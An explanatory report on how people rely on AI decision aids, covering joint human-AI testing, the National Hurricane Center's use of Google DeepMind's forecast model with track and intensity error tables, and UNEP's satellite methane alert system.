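When 5% of predictions are wrong, the average gain is 51.5%. The average stays positive until about 35% are wrong, so a hospital that looked only at the average could approve a tool that misled its nurses in one case out of three.

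The average also gives every point on the scale equal weight, although the consequences can differ enormously. Suppose a plant's AI system gives advice on 100 upsets (the numbers are again invented). In 95 of them, the operator responds a little faster and saves $1,000. In the other five, the system describes a serious fault as harmless, the operator believes it, and each delay costs $50,000. The plant gains $95,000 and loses $250,000, even though the advice helped 95% of the time. A score from 0 to 10 cannot capture this, because the worst answer is only ten points below the best.

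Reporting results separately for right and wrong advice solves the first problem. Solving the second also requires estimating the damage in each case, which plants can often do from their repair and downtime costs.

### Testing people and AI together

The three researchers have developed a method for this since 2020, called Joint Activity Testing. It measures how people perform with an AI system on cases of increasing difficulty, including cases where the system does well, moderately and badly. A plant could apply the idea to its past upsets in four steps:

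1. Run the AI system on past upsets whose causes are known, and sort them by how accurate its output was.
2. Choose upsets from the whole range, including some that the system got badly wrong.
3. Give each upset to some operators with the AI output and to others without it. No operator should see the same upset twice, because the second attempt would partly test memory.
4. Compare the two groups separately for good, mediocre and poor output.

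The results show how much good advice helps, how much bad advice hurts, and at what point advice starts to do harm. Testing the AI system alone can't show this, nor can users' opinions reliably. The staff in Law and colleagues' study preferred the format they did worse with, and Morey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by METR, an AI nonprofit, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

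To include enough errors, a test of this kind has to show them far more often than operators would meet them at work, so it can underestimate over-reliance. If a third of the advice in the test is wrong, operators will soon become suspicious, whereas at work they may see fifty good recommendations before the first bad one. Adding many correct cases would reduce the problem but make the test longer and more expensive.

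Joint testing is already slow and costly, as its developers admit. Most of their earlier studies had only 20 to 30 participants. They also report that every test has revealed significant vulnerabilities, which suggests that buyers should not wait for a system that shows none. It is more useful to compare the harm from each available system's bad advice with the benefit of its good advice.

Morey and colleagues add that fixing the errors found in a test does not make a system safe, because no test covers every situation and a fix can create new weaknesses. They recommend concentrating on whether people can recognise and recover from an unexpected failure. The advice is sound, but known errors are still worth fixing, since a summary that omits sensor faults, for instance, will keep omitting them until someone changes the rules.

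### From nursing students to plant operators

The students lack the experience of veteran operators, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how much that matters. Morey and colleagues cite research in which neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who recovered from its mistakes. BabyTalk found no reliable difference between junior and senior staff, though its groups had only eight or nine people each. An operator who has run the same unit for 20 years may still be harder to mislead about that unit than a student is about an unfamiliar patient. The operator may also be quicker to reject correct advice, as some participants in the formaldehyde simulation did, and the students' ratings are a poor guide to that kind of error.

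Past cases also leave out much of the work. A nurse on a ward can examine the patient, ask a colleague and look again ten minutes later. An operator can send someone to the pump, and can often see within minutes whether an action has worked. These checks would probably reduce the harm from a wrong prediction. But the students dealt with one case at a time, while a real operator may receive the wrong prediction during an alarm flood, with no time for any of these checks.

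Plants also have a technical advantage over hospitals because physical equations link many of their measurements, as in the Argonne heat exchanger, and a program can use these equations to check the AI's prediction independently. Few relationships between a patient's vital signs are as strict. Such a check should make a wrong prediction easier to detect, provided the result appears next to the prediction and the operator does not ignore it the way the nurses ignored the annotations.

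Wrong predictions can probably undo good human judgement in control rooms too, but the percentages do not carry over. Plants with a training simulator can measure their own percentages by replaying past upsets with the AI system's output, including its mistakes, and letting operators phone a colleague or request an inspection as they would on a normal shift.

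## Hurricane forecasters and Google DeepMind's weather model

Operators who want to know how often their plant's AI system is right have to compile a record from the plant's own past upsets. The US National Hurricane Center in Miami already has such a record for the models its forecasters use. While a storm is active, the Center issues an official forecast every six hours, giving the position of the storm's centre and its highest wind speed at eight lead times from 12 to 120 hours. After the season it compares these forecasts with the best track, a final reconstruction of what each storm did, and publishes the errors. These errors are unusually easy to interpret because a hurricane warning can't change what the storm does, whereas an operator's response to a forecast in a plant can change the outcome.

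In 2025 the Center began using an AI model from Google DeepMind. That season the model predicted storm paths better than the official forecast at most lead times, but not storm strength. The forecasters had good reason to rely on it, and could probably have relied on it more for paths.

### From one snapshot to 1,000 possible storms

According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), DeepMind's WeatherNext starts from a snapshot of the world's weather produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and predicts what happens next from patterns in past data. It is not an LLM; Google trained it on a reconstruction of global weather since 1940 and an archive of hurricane tracks and strengths. A physics-based model also starts from current conditions, but it solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. This takes hours on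 a supercomputer, while a trained AI model takes minutes on a laptop.

This speed makes large ensembles practical. An ensemble is a set of runs that start from slightly different conditions and produce different storm forecasts. DeepMind's ensemble had up to 50 runs in 2025 and has up to 1,000 in 2026. If a dangerous outcome has a 1 in 500 chance in the model, 50 runs have only a 10% chance of including it, while 1,000 runs have an 86% chance. The Center scores the average of the runs as a single forecast.

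The archive of storm strengths mattered a great deal because the weather reconstruction is too coarse to show a hurricane's strongest winds. A model trained on the reconstruction alone tends to underestimate how strong storms will be. The European centre's own AI model had this problem in 2025. Its track errors were lower than the official forecast's, but its intensity forecasts were no better than a naive guess. Forecasters therefore can't trust one AI model because another is accurate, or trust a model's intensity forecasts because its track forecasts are accurate.

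### Testing the model before relying on it

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett says that the National Hurricane Center and its partners tested the new AI tools thoroughly before using any for operational decisions. Forecasters then tried them during the 2025 season and gradually included them in their work as they gained experience. Hogsett doesn't mention a minimum score that a model had to reach. According to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), operational use began in late June 2025. In 2026 the Center added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which are programs that combine several models into one forecast.

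The Center also helped Google train the model on best-track data. In KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, the Center's director, Michael Brennan, gives this as a reason for trusting the model. Knowing the training data does not explain an individual forecast, but it helps rule out the problem that spoiled the European intensity forecasts.

A drawback of this close cooperation is that the people who evaluate the model also helped develop it. Hogsett and two of the Center staff who wrote its verification report for 2025 also co-wrote *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), the Nature paper that presents the model. However, the Center used the same scoring method long before the model existed, which leaves little room for favouritism.

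### Skill, or how much a forecast adds

An error of 80 miles may be excellent for an erratic storm and poor for one that moves in a straight line. The Center therefore also calculates skill, which compares a forecast's error with that of a simple baseline:

skill = (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for track forecasts combines the storm's current motion with the behaviour of past storms, without using the current state of the atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, its three-day forecasts missed by an average of 293.5 nautical miles (a nautical mile is 1.15 miles or 1.85 km). The official forecast missed by an average of 81.4 nautical miles, a skill of 72%, and DeepMind's model by 66.5, a skill of 77%.

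A forecast's skill, meaning its improvement over a baseline, can rise even while its errors grow. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives an average error of 20.4 knots for the official five-day intensity forecasts in the Atlantic, 50% more than in the previous five years. But the baseline's error almost doubled, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots, so skill rose from 32% to 46%. The storms were harder to predict, and the forecasters did better than usual given that difficulty. A plant can judge its own forecasting tool in the same way, for example by comparing the tool's errors with those from assuming that the next hour will be like the last.

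### Track and intensity errors in 2025

The comparison by Cangialosi and colleagues includes only forecasts that were available in time. The American physics-based model GFS, for example, finishes about an hour after the official forecast goes out, so the Center uses the previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position. The forecasts in each table row all cover the same cases. HCCA is a consensus aid that weights models by their past performance and corrects their usual biases.

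**Average track error in the Atlantic, 2025 (nautical miles)**

| Lead time | DeepMind | Official | HCCA | European physics model | GFS | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 h | 19.6 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 22.4 | 26.8 | 193 |
| 24 h | 26.4 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 37.8 | 46.0 | 170 |
| 36 h | 34.8 | 41.9 | 43.2 | 53.0 | 64.3 | 155 |
| 48 h | 41.4 | 49.2 | 52.5 | 65.2 | 78.9 | 135 |
| 60 h | 50.8 | 62.2 | 66.3 | 83.6 | 96.7 | 117 |
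| 72 h | 66.5 | 81.4 | 87.4 | 102.7 | 128.6 | 103 |
| 96 h | 111.7 | 113.9 | 118.4 | 126.2 | 221.3 | 78 |
| 120 h | 173.1 | 168.5 | 162.4 | 174.5 | 362.3 | 59 |

**Average intensity error in the Atlantic, 2025 (knots)**

| Lead time | DeepMind | Official | HCCA | Regional hurricane model (HFAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 h | 7.1 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| 24 h | 9.4 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| 36 h | 11.2 | 11.7 | 12.4 | 13.9 |
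| 48 h | 12.3 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.5 |
| 60 h | 13.5 | 14.1 | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| 72 h | 14.6 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 16.2 |
| 96 h | 17.3 | 17.2 | 19.5 | 20.6 |
| 120 h | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 21.8 |

Local 10 reported that DeepMind's model beat the official forecast across nearly every forecast period. That is correct for Atlantic tracks, where the model had the smaller error at seven of the eight lead times. In their abstract, Cangialosi and colleagues credit the model with "slightly better short-range performance", which understates its advantage, since its errors were 15 to 18% smaller from 24 to 72 hours. The two were nearly equal at 96 hours, and the official forecast was 3% better at 120 hours.

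Local 10 also wrote, incorrectly, that the model beat the official intensity forecast across most periods. The model was ahead at three lead times, by at most 0.8 knots, level at one and behind at four. Hogsett overstates the official forecast's performance when he says it surpasses any individual model, which was not true of track forecasts in 2025.

The contrast was sharper in the eastern Pacific. DeepMind's model had the smaller track error at six of eight lead times, including a 27% smaller error at 96 hours, but the official intensity forecast was better at all eight. Over both oceans, the model was more accurate than the official forecast in 16 of the 32 comparisons, equally accurate in one and less accurate in 15.

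The DeepMind model's success with Atlantic tracks is unlikely to be luck. Cangialosi and colleagues list 11 other models and consensus aids, and in 88 comparisons with the official forecast, only HCCA's five-day forecast was more accurate. The DeepMind model's long-range results are much less certain. The 59 five-day forecasts come from at most 11 named storms, because the model was not available for the season's first two. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm also tend to have similar errors. This may be why the model's lead over the official forecast disappeared after three days in the Atlantic but was largest at four days in the Pacific.

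The tables compare the model with forecasters who could see its output before they decided and used it alongside their other information, so they do not compare the model with people working without it.

Such a record also lets operators check a company's claims. Google DeepMind (2026) says its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The 2025 Atlantic figures support this almost exactly for the European physics model, whose error at two days was 65.2 nautical miles, compared with 66.5 for DeepMind's model at three days. Compared with the official forecast, DeepMind's three-day forecasts gained only about nine hours of lead time.

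Google's internal tests were a poor guide to its model's lead over European forecasts in the 2025 season. *DeepMind AI Cyclone Model Enters National Hurricane Center's Operational Workflow* (Particle.news, 2025) reports that the model's five-day tracks in those tests were 140 km closer to the real storm than those of the European ensemble. In 2025, the model's lead over the main European model was about 3 km in the Atlantic and 90 km in the eastern Pacific. The two comparisons cover different storms and use different versions of the European forecast, so the 140 km figure may still be correct for the tests.

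### Three days before Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 185 mph. A week earlier, forecast models had disagreed about where it would go, according to Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends, the future of forecasting is AI* (2025). The Global Forecast System (GFS) predicted that the storm would turn away before reaching Jamaica. DeepMind's model correctly predicted the storm's path and that it would reach Category 5, the highest on the hurricane scale.

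The forecasters found it harder to decide what strength to predict. With almost three days to go, Melissa was a Category 1 hurricane with winds of about 80 mph. The Center had usually raised its intensity forecasts in steps as a storm grew, which often left them too low. This time it predicted Category 5 straight away, which it had never done for such a weak storm. A false alarm would have cost people money and made the next warning less credible, while a late warning would have left them less time to prepare.

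Freedman (2025) reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that DeepMind's model made the forecasters unusually confident that Melissa would strengthen rapidly. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, also credit improved regional hurricane models for that confidence.

The path in the official forecast four days before landfall was off by only about 11 nautical miles. The official intensity forecasts for Melissa were also more accurate than those of every model, including DeepMind's, at nearly every lead time. So the forecasters did not simply copy DeepMind's model, though it helped persuade them that an extreme outcome was likely.

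People remember Melissa because the bold forecast was right. In the same season, the official intensity errors for Hurricane Jerry were large because the storm did not strengthen as predicted. Hogsett and Google both warned Freedman against judging the model by a single storm.

### When averaging models helps

Forecasters rarely follow one model alone. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), Brennan describes the usual method as a blend of the best models. Blending works because errors can cancel out, for instance when one model puts the storm too far east and another too far west. Suppose two models each have a typical error of 100 miles and neither leans consistently to one side. The typical error of their average is then

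100 × √((1 + r) / 2)

where r is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated (r = 0), the average is off by about 71 miles. At a correlation of 0.8 it is off by 95, so the second model adds very little, and if the errors are always identical it adds nothing.

The National Weather Service says that AI and physics-based models make different types of errors, which is a good reason to combine them. But DeepMind's model isn't fully independent of the European one. It starts from the European centre's snapshot of the atmosphere, so a mistake in that snapshot can cause errors in both models' forecasts.

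Models of the same kind can also make the same error. Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026) reports that the European model and GFS both predicted landfall near Louisiana or Mississippi for Hurricane Isaias in October 2026. The storm came ashore in Florida. A forecaster who treated the two models' agreement as independent confirmation would have been too confident.

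A plain average can even make a forecast worse when one model is much better than the other. With typical errors a and b, the average has a typical error of

½ × √(a² + b² + 2rab)

The three-day Atlantic errors of DeepMind's model and the European physics model, 66.5 and 102.7 nautical miles, can serve as rough values for a and b. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of the two forecasts would be off by about 74 nautical miles, so the forecaster would do better with DeepMind's model alone. The plain average is better only if the correlation is below about 0.2. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weights would be 88% for DeepMind and 12% for the European model, and would reduce the error only to about 66 nautical miles.

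This favours weighted aids such as HCCA over a blend that weights every model equally. In a passage that earthstuff quotes in *WeatherNext*, Alet and colleagues report that including their model in a weighted consensus substantially improves the consensus. The improvement is over the consensus without their model, and not necessarily over the model alone.

### Preliminary results from 2026

James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, has compiled forecast errors for 2026 ahead of the Center's final verification. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) presents his figures up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones by as much as 30% at five days. The two were about equally accurate on intensity, and HCCA was more accurate than both.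 *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model still led on track accuracy in mid-October.

These results provide little evidence about the Atlantic. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts 10 named storms there, only one of which, Isaias, became a hurricane. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026). The long-range lead therefore probably comes mostly from the Pacific, where the model was already strongest at long range in 2025.

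The Center's forecasts for Isaias show how far its reliance had grown. From the first advisory, the Center predicted a Category 2 hurricane, in line with DeepMind's model, while many physics-based models showed a weaker storm on a different track. Isaias made landfall as a Category 2 near Destin, Florida, on 9 October. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) describes how the Center had moved its track east two days earlier, but not as far as DeepMind's model or HCCA. Lowry cites an analysis by the weather company HurriLab in which DeepMind's model came closest to the actual landfall, so matching that model's track would probably have been better. Hogsett founded HurriLab in June 2026, after leading the Center's adoption of AI models, and is therefore not a neutral judge.

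The forecasters again predicted intensity better than the model. Brennan told reporters that the official forecast for Isaias was 20 to 40% more accurate, according to Infobae. He added that the model had poorly predicted the track of Hurricane Simon in the Pacific.

### The price of a steady forecast

The National Hurricane Center prefers to change its forecasts gradually, even at some loss of accuracy, because people who organise an evacuation need a forecast that doesn't swing back and forth every six hours.

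In a hypothetical example, the model suddenly moves its predicted landfall 80 miles east, and the forecasters close half of the remaining gap with each new forecast, issued every six hours. If the shift is real, the official forecast is 40 miles behind at first, 20 miles behind after six hours and 10 after twelve. If the shift is a fluke and the model's next run reverses it, the public has seen the forecast swing 40 miles instead of 80.

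A forecast with a lower average error is not always more useful. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error, but its forecasts jumped around while the official forecast shifted steadily east. In Franklin's view, the official forecast settled on the right track sooner.

Keeping forecasts consistent is a weaker reason to adjust them gradually when the AI model is itself steadier than the others. Brennan told KSL that the AI models had been more consistent than the physics-based ones for Isaias. In that situation, adjusting gradually reduces accuracy and has little benefit.

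### Where forecasters should rely on the model more

If the Center had copied DeepMind's Atlantic tracks in 2025, its three-day error would have been 15 nautical miles smaller. But nobody could have known this at the start of the season, so it was sensible to give a new model limited weight. By autumn 2026 the model had produced the most accurate track forecasts for two seasons. Forecasters who still discounted its tracks only because it was new would be under-relying on it, and people on the coast would get less accurate warnings.

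However, copying everything from the model would have been a mistake, because the 12-hour intensity error in the Atlantic would have risen from 6.1 to 7.1 knots, and the five-day error in the eastern Pacific from 14.2 to 16.7 knots. Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, told The Straits Times that one advantage forecasters have is that they look at live aircraft and satellite data. It therefore makes sense for forecasters to rely heavily on the model for tracks, especially from one to three days ahead, and less for intensity.

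Caution is most important for rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. Such cases made up about 10% of the Atlantic forecasts in 2025, so a model that never predicted one would be right 90% of the time and useless. The Center avoids this problem with the critical success index:

critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

A model that never predicts rapid intensification scores 0. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts had a higher index than the models in both oceans and detected more of the cases. In the diagram for 2025 alone, DeepMind's model scored about the same as HWFI, an older regional hurricane model.

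Local 10 reports a more favourable result from another test, in which DeepMind's ensemble was the best at predicting rapid intensification two to three days ahead, though it struggled at shorter range. The two findings are compatible, because if the storm strengthens on Monday in some runs and on Tuesday in others, the average wind speed across the runs rises slowly and may never increase by 30 knots in a day. Forecasters should look at how many runs show a sudden jump, not only at the average.

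Researchers at the University at Albany, who did not help develop the model, examined 385 storms from June 2022 to May 2026. According to 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the model matched human forecasters in forecasts beyond one day and raised fewer false alarms about rapid intensification than existing tools. The "official" side that the model beat in the headline is the US government's hurricane model, not the Center's forecast.

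The study also found two weaknesses, which 中村 (2026) describes for Japanese readers in *AIの台風予報は、どこまで頼りになるか*. The model tended to make storms too weak, increasingly so at longer range, and it was poorly calibrated, giving ranges of likely wind speeds that were too narrow. Forecasters should therefore not take close agreement among the model's runs as proof that a forecast is reliable. The Center's own forecast cone for tracks avoids this problem because its size is based on past errors. Each circle in the cone is just large enough to contain two thirds of the official track errors from the previous five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the three-day circle has a radius of 95 nautical miles.

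Nobody can fully explain why the model produces a particular forecast. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, told KJZZ that forecasters don't know why it is right or wrong. Franklin pointed out to Freedman that nothing ties its answers to physics. A long track record can partly make up for the lack of an explanation, but only for storms that resemble those in the record. Melissa, one of the strongest Atlantic hurricanes ever observed, is some evidence that the model can also handle extremes.

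A model's track record also applies only to the version that was tested. The Albany study tested an older version of Google's model. In September 2025 Google updated the program that tracks hurricanes in the model's output, and in 2026 it introduced WeatherNext 3. A forecaster who has learned to add a few knots to the model's intensity forecasts will overshoot if the new version no longer underestimates intensity. Weather services and plants that rely on a model because of its record should run each new version on the old cases before trusting it as much as the old one.

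## Methane alerts sent to oil and gas operators

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) alerts oil and gas operators to methane leaks through its Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which combines satellite images, AI and human analysts. A gas field manager who is told that a well is leaking tonnes of methane an hour can't see the gas and, unlike the hurricane forecasters who used DeepMind's model, usually has no record by which to judge the warning. MARS started in 2023 and had issued more than 5,000 alerts in 33 countries by July 2026, according to WAM's *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026). Only 13% of them received a response. Poor alerts are probably not the main reason, because the analysts reject a great many false alarms before anyone outside UNEP sees them, and the response rate differs enormously between countries.

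### One leaking valve in Kazakhstan

*Artificial intelligence for methane detection* (Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened after a NASA sensor on the International Space Station detected methane over a site in Kazakhstan's Middle Caspian Basin in June 2023.

The public Sentinel-2 and Landsat satellites together photograph most places every two days. Methane absorbs some of the infrared light that the ground reflects, so a plume slightly darkens one infrared band. Every morning, an AI model called MARS-S2L compares new images of about 3,800 sites with an earlier cloud-free image of each site. The model also receives the wind speed and direction. It estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a plume, and flags the image if at least 100 connected pixels exceed a probability threshold. Between 19 July and 22 August 2024, it detected nine plumes at the Kazakh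 site.

An analyst then examines each flagged image, because thin cloud, smoke or a change in the ground between the two images can look like methane. The analyst checks whether the suspected plume follows something on the ground, such as a road, and whether it points downwind. At least two analysts inspect each plume, and another has to confirm it before UNEP notifies anyone.

UNEP uses the outline of the plume to estimate how much methane is escaping, which in Kazakhstan averaged 2.3 tonnes an hour. It sends a notice to the company and to a contact person chosen by the government. After a few days, a case manager asks whether they have acted and asks them to fill in a feedback form. The Kazakh operator inspected the site, found a faulty valve and replaced it on 7 April 2025. Later images from several satellites showed no methane.

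More than seven months passed between the ninth plume and the repair. If the valve leaked at 2.3 tonnes an hour throughout, it released about 12,600 tonnes in that time.

### Why UNEP accepts so many false flags

Mateo-Garcia and colleagues tested MARS-S2L on 43,529 images from 2024, in which analysts had confirmed 1,813 plumes. The model found 79% of the plumes and wrongly flagged 8% of the images without one. It did about as well at 697 sites that were not in its training data (78% and 8%). Because only about 4% of the images contained a plume, most flags were false, as with the predicted upsets in the chemical plant. The table applies the published rates to the test images, assuming one plume per image, and adds a stricter threshold that the researchers also report.

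| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Plumes found | 79% | 58% |
| False-alarm rate | 8% | 1% |
| True flags | 1,432 | 1,052 |
| False flags | 3,337 | 417 |
| Share of flags that are true | 30% | 72% |

The lower threshold yields 380 more plumes and 2,920 more false flags, or about eight false flags for each extra plume. An analyst takes up to five minutes to mark up an image by hand, so each extra plume requires less than 40 minutes of work. That time is well spent when the plume may come from a well that has leaked for years.

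A second model searches whole satellite scenes from three more sensitive sensors, so it can find leaks at unknown sites, but it gives the analysts far more work. In its first eleven months, the analysts confirmed 2,851 of its flags and rejected 28,738, according to *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025). At most 9% of the reviewed flags were correct, and the share may be lower because an analyst can confirm a plume without rejecting the false flags around it. The analysts also found 1,076 plumes that the model had missed. Another 112,778 flags were still waiting for review, so operators had not been alerted to any real leaks among them.

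UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) gives UNEP's latest figures for the whole system. UNEP reports that AI flagged 80 to 85% of the confirmed plumes before an expert looked at them, and that analysts can now process 12 to 15 times more data.

All these detection rates count only plumes that somebody eventually confirmed, so a leak that both the model and the analysts miss doesn't lower the rate. Many plumes may go uncounted this way. A Google model described in *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* found 79% of the plumes that people had marked by hand in one set of scenes, but it also identified twice as many plausible plumes as the people had. Some of the extra ones may be false.

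Experiments with deliberate releases avoid this problem because the researchers know how much gas they let out. MARS-S2L detected every release above 3 tonnes an hour in two such experiments, but only five of 13 between 0.75 and 2 tonnes. A site with no alerts may still be leaking a tonne an hour.

The number of false flags that survive the analysts' review is harder to estimate. Suppose each of three analysts accepts 10% of the false flags. If their errors are independent, one false flag in 1,000 becomes an alert, or about three of the 3,337 in the table. If they all make the same errors, such as misreading the same patch of dark soil, one in ten does, or about 334. The true number should be much closer to three, because the analysts can also look at earlier and later images of the site. But they all work from the same satellite data, so a third review removes fewer false flags than it would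 if their errors were independent.

### From a plume to tonnes per hour

A satellite image shows how much methane is in the air, but a regulator wants to know how fast it is escaping. UNEP uses a method called integrated mass enhancement:

emission rate = effective wind speed × excess methane mass ÷ plume length

The excess mass is the methane above the normal background level, added up over all pixels in the plume. The effective wind speed is the speed at which the plume as a whole drifts away from its source. As an invented example, suppose the wind speed is 3 metres a second, the excess mass is 500 kilograms and the plume is 1,500 metres long. The gas takes 1,500 ÷ 3 = 500 seconds to travel the length of the plume, so the 500 kilograms escaped in the 500 seconds before the image was taken, at a rate of 1 kilogram a second, or 3.6 tonnes an hour.

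The wind speed comes from global weather data rather than from an instrument at the site. If it is wrong by 30%, so is the result, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 4.7 tonnes an hour. The other two quantities add errors of their own. With an uncertainty of 20% in the mass and 10% in the length, and if the three errors are unrelated, the total is

√(30² + 20² + 10²) ≈ 37%

UNEP's own records show a similar uncertainty. UNEP IMEO's software page *MARS-S2L* gives two example estimates of 7.8 and 9.6 tonnes an hour, with standard deviations of 2.9 and 4.0, or about 40% of each estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true rate in the first example has a two-in-three chance of being between 4.8 and 10.7 tonnes an hour. Both examples come from the same satellite pass over Algeria and are less than 100 metres apart, so they may be two outlines of one plume. If so, redrawing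 the outline changed the estimate by about a quarter.

An emission rate given without its margin of error can therefore mislead the recipient. An operator whose meters show a loss of 2.6 tonnes an hour may dismiss an alert that estimates 3.6, although the two figures agree within the margin of error. The estimate also affects how quickly officials act. The International Energy Agency's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* ranks alerts by emission rate and by whether the source has leaked before. It allows 30 days to deal with the most urgent alerts and 90 days for the least. A 30% error in the wind speed could put a leak in the wrong urgency class.

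Averaging repeated detections gives a better estimate because random errors partly cancel. If the errors in the nine Kazakh estimates were independent and each about 37%, the average would be uncertain by only about 12%. Averaging would not reduce an error common to all nine, such as weather data that always overstate the wind in that valley.

The total amount released is much less certain than the rate, because a satellite pass measures a leak at a single moment and doesn't show how long it lasted. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues estimate that the releases behind 2,776 detections, which led to notices between January 2024 and February 2026, totaled about 56,000 tonnes of methane. They assume each release lasted three hours, which they call very conservative. If each had lasted a day, the total would be eight times as high.

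### What the recipient can check

Mateo-Garcia and colleagues list what a notice contains. Most of the items help recipients find the leak, but few help them judge whether the interpretation is right.

| Item in the notice | Can the recipient check it? |
|---|---|
| Picture of the plume | Partly. The original images are public, but analysing them takes a specialist. |
| Name and location of the facility | Yes, with a map or a visit. |
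| Likely owner and operator | Yes, from company or government records. |
| Emission rate | Only roughly, and only with the wind speed, mass and length behind it. |
| Number of earlier detections | Yes, if the notice gives their dates. |

The list does not include the time of the satellite pass, but the notice probably does, since UNEP stores it to the second. The time is the most useful item for an operator with a logbook, who can look up whether a flare was out or a tank was venting at that moment. At the Zaggut Station in Libya, for example, the wind had blown out a flare, and the operator relit it. If the site has a wind gauge, the operator can also compare its reading with the wind speed used in UNEP's estimate.

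The analyst can compare images from different days and check them against the wind, but only the operator can see which part is broken. No satellite could have shown that the methane at another Libyan site came from tanks of oil-based drilling mud, or that methane in Yemen came from a broken casing deep inside a well.

A satellite cannot detect a short release after it has ended. If a tank vents for three hours at a random time and a satellite passes once every 48 hours, the chance that it takes a picture during the release is about 6%. A crew that responds to an alert the next day may find nothing wrong because the alert was false, the release has ended, or they looked in the wrong place. Unless the site's own instruments recorded the release, nobody can tell which, so it is hard to calculate the share of false alerts from operators' replies.

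Satellite images taken after a repair are better evidence that it failed than that it worked. In Yemen, the operator stopped production and tried to repair the well, but satellites kept detecting methane, and the operator permanently shut the well on 13 April 2025. A repair that reduced a leak from 5 tonnes an hour to 1 would look complete in most images. Intermittent leaks can also be missed. If a source leaks half of the time and the model detects it in 79% of the images taken while it leaks, there is an 8% chance that five clear images in a row would show no plume, even without any repair. With ten images the chance falls below 1%, so it is worth waiting a few weeks before concluding that a repair worked.

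### Why most alerts go unanswered

The response rate to methane alerts rose from 1% to 12% in a year, according to Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks* (2025), and has barely moved since. The UN wants countries to answer 80% of alerts by 2030. Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026) reported that ten countries were at that level in June 2026. By November there were 13, nine of which had answered every alert, according to Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026). By then, UNEP had confirmed that operators had dealt with 46 major sources.

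The response rate is a crude measure of how many leaks get fixed, because a company may reply without making a repair or fix a leak without replying. The rate also counts alerts rather than leaks. The 2,776 detections came from 458 sources, an average of about six each, so one neglected well can add many unanswered alerts.

The differences between countries are the best available evidence about why so few alerts are answered. If ten countries answered at least 80% of their alerts while the global rate was 13%, those ten received at most 16% of all alerts (assuming the rates cover the same period). The other 23 countries received the rest and answered less than 13% of them. UNEP's procedure is the same everywhere, so the content of the notices can't explain the gap. Workload may explain part of it, since a ministry with three alerts a year can answer them all more easily than one with 300.

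Individual cases suggest that having someone responsible for replying helps. Satellite archives show 130 plumes from the Yemeni well, the earliest from January 2022. Yemen appointed a contact person in December 2024, UNEP then sent its notice, and the well was shut by mid-April. In Algeria, a gas disposal facility had been leaking since at least 1999. UNEP sent notices from June 2024 and trained officials in the country, and the leak stopped on 14 October. UNEP selected these success stories, so they don't show how often having a contact person fails to stop a leak.

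The IEA advises governments to give their officials the legal power to make operators reply and carry out repairs, and enough resources to follow up. This advice suggests, but does not show, that some officials lack both. The IEA's own timetable is voluntary. UNEP plans to help countries interpret alerts as well as respond to them, so it apparently considers a lack of expertise part of the problem.

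Other explanations are plausible but more speculative. Some recipients may doubt the alerts, especially if they once sent a crew and found nothing. Others may fear liability, because a reply can amount to a written admission that the company released methane. Not replying offers limited protection, however, because UNEP publishes confirmed plumes and publicly reports whether anyone answered the alert.

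Cost is a less convincing reason for ignoring an alert altogether. The United Nations says that existing technology could prevent about 75% of methane emissions from oil and gas, often at low or negative cost. In a hypothetical case where gas is worth $150 a tonne and a crew's visit costs $2,000, a leak of 3.6 tonnes an hour wastes about $13,000 a day. If the visit would end a real leak a day earlier, it pays for itself on average even when the alert has only a 16% chance of being right. But this assumes that the company can sell the gas it saves. At a remote oil field without a pipeline, the gas may be worth nothing, and stopping the leak may mean closing a profitable well.

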